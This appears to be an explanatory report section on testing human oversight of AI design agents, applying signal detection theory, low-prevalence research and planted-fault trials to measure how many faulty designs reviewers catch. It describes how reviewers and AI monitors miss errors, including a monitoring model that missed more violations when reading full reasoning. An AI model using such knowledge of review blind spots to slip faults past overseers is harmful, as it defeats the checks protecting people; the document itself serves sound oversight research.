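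Some of a reviewer's work cannot be scored against a correct answer, such as choosing between a lighter vacuum cleaner and a quieter one, or taking responsibility for releasing a part. These tasks are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not show that the person will notice a wrong load.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose an agent submits 100 parts, two of them dangerously weak. Approving everything is right in 98 cases. A reviewer who catches one of the weak parts but wrongly rejects four sound ones is right in only 95, so by this measure the review made the result worse. The company may still prefer to have the reviewer, because retesting four sound parts takes some time and money, while a weak part could injure someone.

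## Measuring how many errors a review process catches

That reviewer's value depends on how many weak parts they catch. A company's ordinary records don't show this, because they include every approval and rejection but not the faults that nobody noticed.

### What ordinary records leave out

An approval rate depends on both the quality of the agent's work and how carefully the reviewer checks it. The AI proxy in MarkovSim approved about 80% of the work it saw, a rate it could have reached by rejecting exactly the faulty steps or by approving most of them. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, which would raise the approval rate without improving the designs.

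A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors a review catches, because an engineer who feels sure of a design may simply agree with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read an AI model's reasoning about a moral question, sometimes with planted errors. People's trust in the system correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with its verdict. When the reasoning left out an essential premise, only 39% of readers reported an error, and average trust was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, not far below the 3.2 for sound reasoning.

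A signature shows that someone approved the design, and a checklist can add that this person had training and a working stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such a checklist can rest on the assumption that oversight works without showing that it does. They describe an alternative, which is to observe whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. They consider such tests expensive and hard to transfer from one setting to another, and note that some goals, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Testing is easier in engineering, where a tester can put a wrong load into a bracket design and know exactly what a reviewer should find.

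### Sensitivity and criterion

A test of this kind produces two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty designs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound designs that the reviewer rejects. Neither is informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects every design has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that every design arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects the design if the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty designs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this theory to people who oversee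 AI. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with *z*(0.5) equal to 0. For a reviewer who rejects 60% of faulty designs and 5% of sound ones, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.9 and *c* is about 0.7. A reviewer who cannot tell faulty designs from sound ones has a *d′* of 0. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

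The distinction matters because a manager can lower the criterion by telling reviewers to reject whenever they are in doubt, but raising sensitivity is harder. It takes better information, more skill or more time.

### How many faults escape from 200 designs

Suppose a design agent submits 200 designs, of which 30 are faulty. Automatic checks catch half of the faulty designs and wrongly stop 10% of the 170 sound ones, so 15 faulty and 153 sound designs reach the reviewer. The table compares four possible reviewers:

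| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Faulty designs released | Sound designs rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from the example above | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 6 | 8 | 90% |
| Equally able but stricter | 85% | 20% | 1.9 | −0.1 | 2 | 31 | 74% |
| Shares the checks' blind spots | 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12 | 8 | 94% |
| Rejects one design in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.3 | 13 or 14 | 15 | 90% |

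With the first reviewer, 4% of released designs are faulty (6 of about 151), whereas 9% would be (15 of 168) if there were no reviewer. The random reviewer approves designs at the same rate as the first reviewer but lets through more than twice as many faulty ones.

The third reviewer is the most worrying, because a company could easily assume that this reviewer and the checks catch different errors. If both only compare the simulation with the brief, neither will catch a wrong load in the brief. In that case, 12 faulty designs are released, nearly 8% of all releases. The review is barely better than having no reviewer, although its 94% approval rate looks reassuring.

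The stricter reviewer stops about four more faulty designs than the first but also rejects 23 more sound ones. The stricter reviewer is better if missing a faulty design does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which is almost certainly true for a part that could injure someone.

A single *d′* can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. In the study by Park and colleagues, readers reported an error in 69% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself, 39% when it left something out, and 15.5% when it was sound. By the formula above, *d′* is about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions. These were ordinary readers judging moral questions, but engineers could plausibly miss omissions too, because nothing on the page looks wrong when a simulation leaves out crimping.

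### Signal detection applied to AI reviewers

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used signal detection to test five language models that reviewed another AI system's work. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, and the recommendation either met them all or failed exactly one. The reviewing model also saw customer reviews and, in most versions, a trace of the checks that the recommending system supposedly made. The researchers wrote these traces themselves and kept everything else the same.

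| Trace shown | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 | 80% |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 | 75% |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 | 70% |

With longer traces, the models were more likely to reject restaurant recommendations but about as good at telling good ones from bad. Accuracy alone would suggest that they had become worse judges. Two Claude models hardly changed, while one Qwen model rejected nearly every good recommendation when the trace was detailed.

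Some of the false alarms occurred because the customer reviews, in the versions behind the table, did not name the restaurant they described. About 60% of the wrongful rejections cited this omission. Adding the name eliminated that complaint and reduced false alarms in every model. The equivalent in a design file is to label every simulation result with the version of the part it belongs to.

The experiment shows little about hidden errors, because the evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen. Hit rates were also so close to 100% that detection had almost no room to improve. In OpenAI's simulated security test, reading the full reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitoring model missed far more violations. A team therefore cannot assume that a trace will make its reviewers either more trusting or more suspicious. Neither experiment used human reviewers.

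### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Better automatic checks might make the reviewer worse at finding faulty designs, because fewer of the designs that reach the reviewer would be faulty. If the checks caught 28 of the 30 faulty designs instead of 15, only about 1% of the designs that reach the reviewer would be faulty.

The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the pictures contained the target with one in which at most 30% did, usually 2–5%. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' *g* = −1.80 for the criterion), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. In individual experiments, miss rates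 have risen from 10% to 30–40% when only the target's frequency changed. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

This can happen to the reviewer in the worked example without any loss of ability. Suppose *d′* stays at 1.9, but after months of sound designs the reviewer raises the threshold until the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. The hit rate then falls from 60% to 33%. Because nearly all the designs are sound, the reviewer will still make fewer mistakes overall, so the change may feel like an improvement.

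The effect may be smaller in design review. People who were told after every picture whether they were right showed a larger shift than people who got no feedback, and engineers seldom find out so quickly. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the shift reverses, and they begin to see the rare category where it is absent. The average shift is also probably overstated, since effects were larger in small studies, and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

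Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed missed targets mainly to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions should help more than a reminder to be strict. Scanning a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading a design file for 40 minutes, so the size of the effect in design review is unknown.

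Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a letter T among many Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added displays that all contained a T, and told the students so after they answered each one, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms.

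In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained a T, the students became no better at finding an O. So a company that plants only wrong loads in its designs probably won't make its reviewers more alert to wrong materials.

### Planting faults in normal work

Airports already test people in this way. According to Becker and colleagues, software in many countries projects false weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards that the image was false. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to retrain. A company can do something similar with its engineers:

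1. Collect faults from real failures, such as the agent's past silent errors, reviewers' corrections and customers' complaints. Faults that somebody invents for the test may be much easier to find than the agent's own.
2. Include errors of intent, for example a factory model that doubles demand twice or a bracket designed for a load that nobody will keep to. Reviewers need access to the same client notes as usual, or they will have no fair chance of noticing.
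3. Rerun the simulation with the fault in place, so that the results, the pictures and the agent's explanation agree with each other. Then run the automatic checks and keep only the faults that pass, because a reviewer would never see the others.
4. Ask a second engineer to confirm that each file contains only the planted fault, and that the designs used to measure false alarms really are sound.
5. Mix the files into normal work, with the usual format and deadlines. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but not when.
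6. Before the review starts, block the planted versions in the release and purchasing software. Someone outside the review team should keep the list and remove each file once the reviewer has decided.
7. Ask reviewers to name the fault, and count a hit only if they name the right one. A reviewer who rejects a bracket for its colour has not found the wrong load.
8. Record how long each review takes. If reviewers spend an hour on files they suspect of being tests and ten minutes on the rest, the hit rate will not describe their ordinary work.

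Planting many faults in a short period makes faulty designs more common than usual, which probably makes reviewers more alert. Such a test will therefore tend to overstate the share of faults that reviewers catch when faults are rare. Planting one or two faults per reviewer per month would disturb the work less and might keep reviewers attentive, but the results would take much longer to accumulate.

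### How much a small test can settle

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate runs from about 39% to 78%. In the worked example, they might therefore miss anywhere from three to nine faulty designs. If they find 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%.

It helps to decide in advance what hit rate the company needs. Suppose it wants at most 2% of released designs to be faulty. If 15 faulty designs reach the reviewer and the false alarm rate is 5%, the reviewer can miss at most three, so the hit rate has to be about 80%. Catching 12 out of 20 would then be fairly strong evidence that the process is inadequate, because 80% lies just above the interval for that result. But catching 18 out of 20 would not show that the process is good enough, because with so small a test the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

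Several reviewers can pool their results to reach a useful number sooner, but the average may hide one person who misses nearly everything. The company should also count each kind of fault separately. Finding all ten wrong loads but only two of ten errors of intent gives the same total, 12 out of 20, as finding six of each, but the two results call for different responses.

### Comparing review with and without the trace

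Planted faults can also be used to test whether the agent's reasoning trace helps reviewers. Existing studies give only hints, because none concerns engineering design. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), groups of 25 people judged an AI model's answers. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. People who saw only the solution accepted 57.3%, and 47.3% of those were wrong.

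Multiplying the figures shows that both groups accepted wrong answers in about 27% of all cases, so the higher acceptance with traces came from accepting more correct answers. The study interprets it as a sign that traces persuade people, but if both groups judged the same questions, the trace reduced false alarms without reducing the number of errors caught. With such small groups, this could still be chance.

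The format of the trace may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning traces in six formats, some with a planted error. The most popular format set out a plan before carrying it out, but people located the error in only 57% of its faulty traces, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning, so asking reviewers which format they like best is evidently not a good way to choose one. The false alarm rates were 19.2% for the plan format and 7.7% for step-by-step reasoning, but these percentages are consistent with 5 and 2 mistakes out of 26, so the difference means little.

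Reviewers may rely more on evidence than on explanations. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both available source passages for every claim. A fair trial should therefore give every reviewer the brief, the simulation results and the links to the runs, and vary only whether the file also contains the agent's reasoning. Otherwise, the effect of the reasoning could not be separated from the effect of the evidence.

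Each reviewer should see half of the files with the trace and half without, in random order, and never the same design twice. Across the team, every design should appear equally often in both forms, so that neither form gets the easier faults. A team needs roughly 150 reviews of faulty designs with the trace and 150 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. Ten engineers would each have to review 30 designs with planted faults, as well as the sound designs.

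Before the trial starts, the team should agree on what it will do with each result:

| With the trace, reviewers have | Likely explanation | Change to the process |
|---|---|---|
| More hits and no more false alarms | The trace helps them find faults | Include it in every review |
| More hits and more false alarms | They may only have become stricter | Keep it if the extra hits are worth the extra rejections |
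| Fewer hits and fewer false alarms | The trace reassures them | Show it only after they have recorded a first judgement |
| Fewer hits and no fewer false alarms | The trace distracts or misleads them | Leave it out of the review and store it for investigations |
| No clear difference | The effect is small or the trial was too small | Use whichever version takes less time |

Calculating *d′* for both versions helps to separate the second and third rows from real changes in ability.

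If reviewers miss a kind of fault whether or not they have the trace, changing the file is unlikely to be enough. If they overlook crimping force, for example, the company could ask a technician who loads stents to join the review, then plant the same kind of fault again to see whether the technician finds it.
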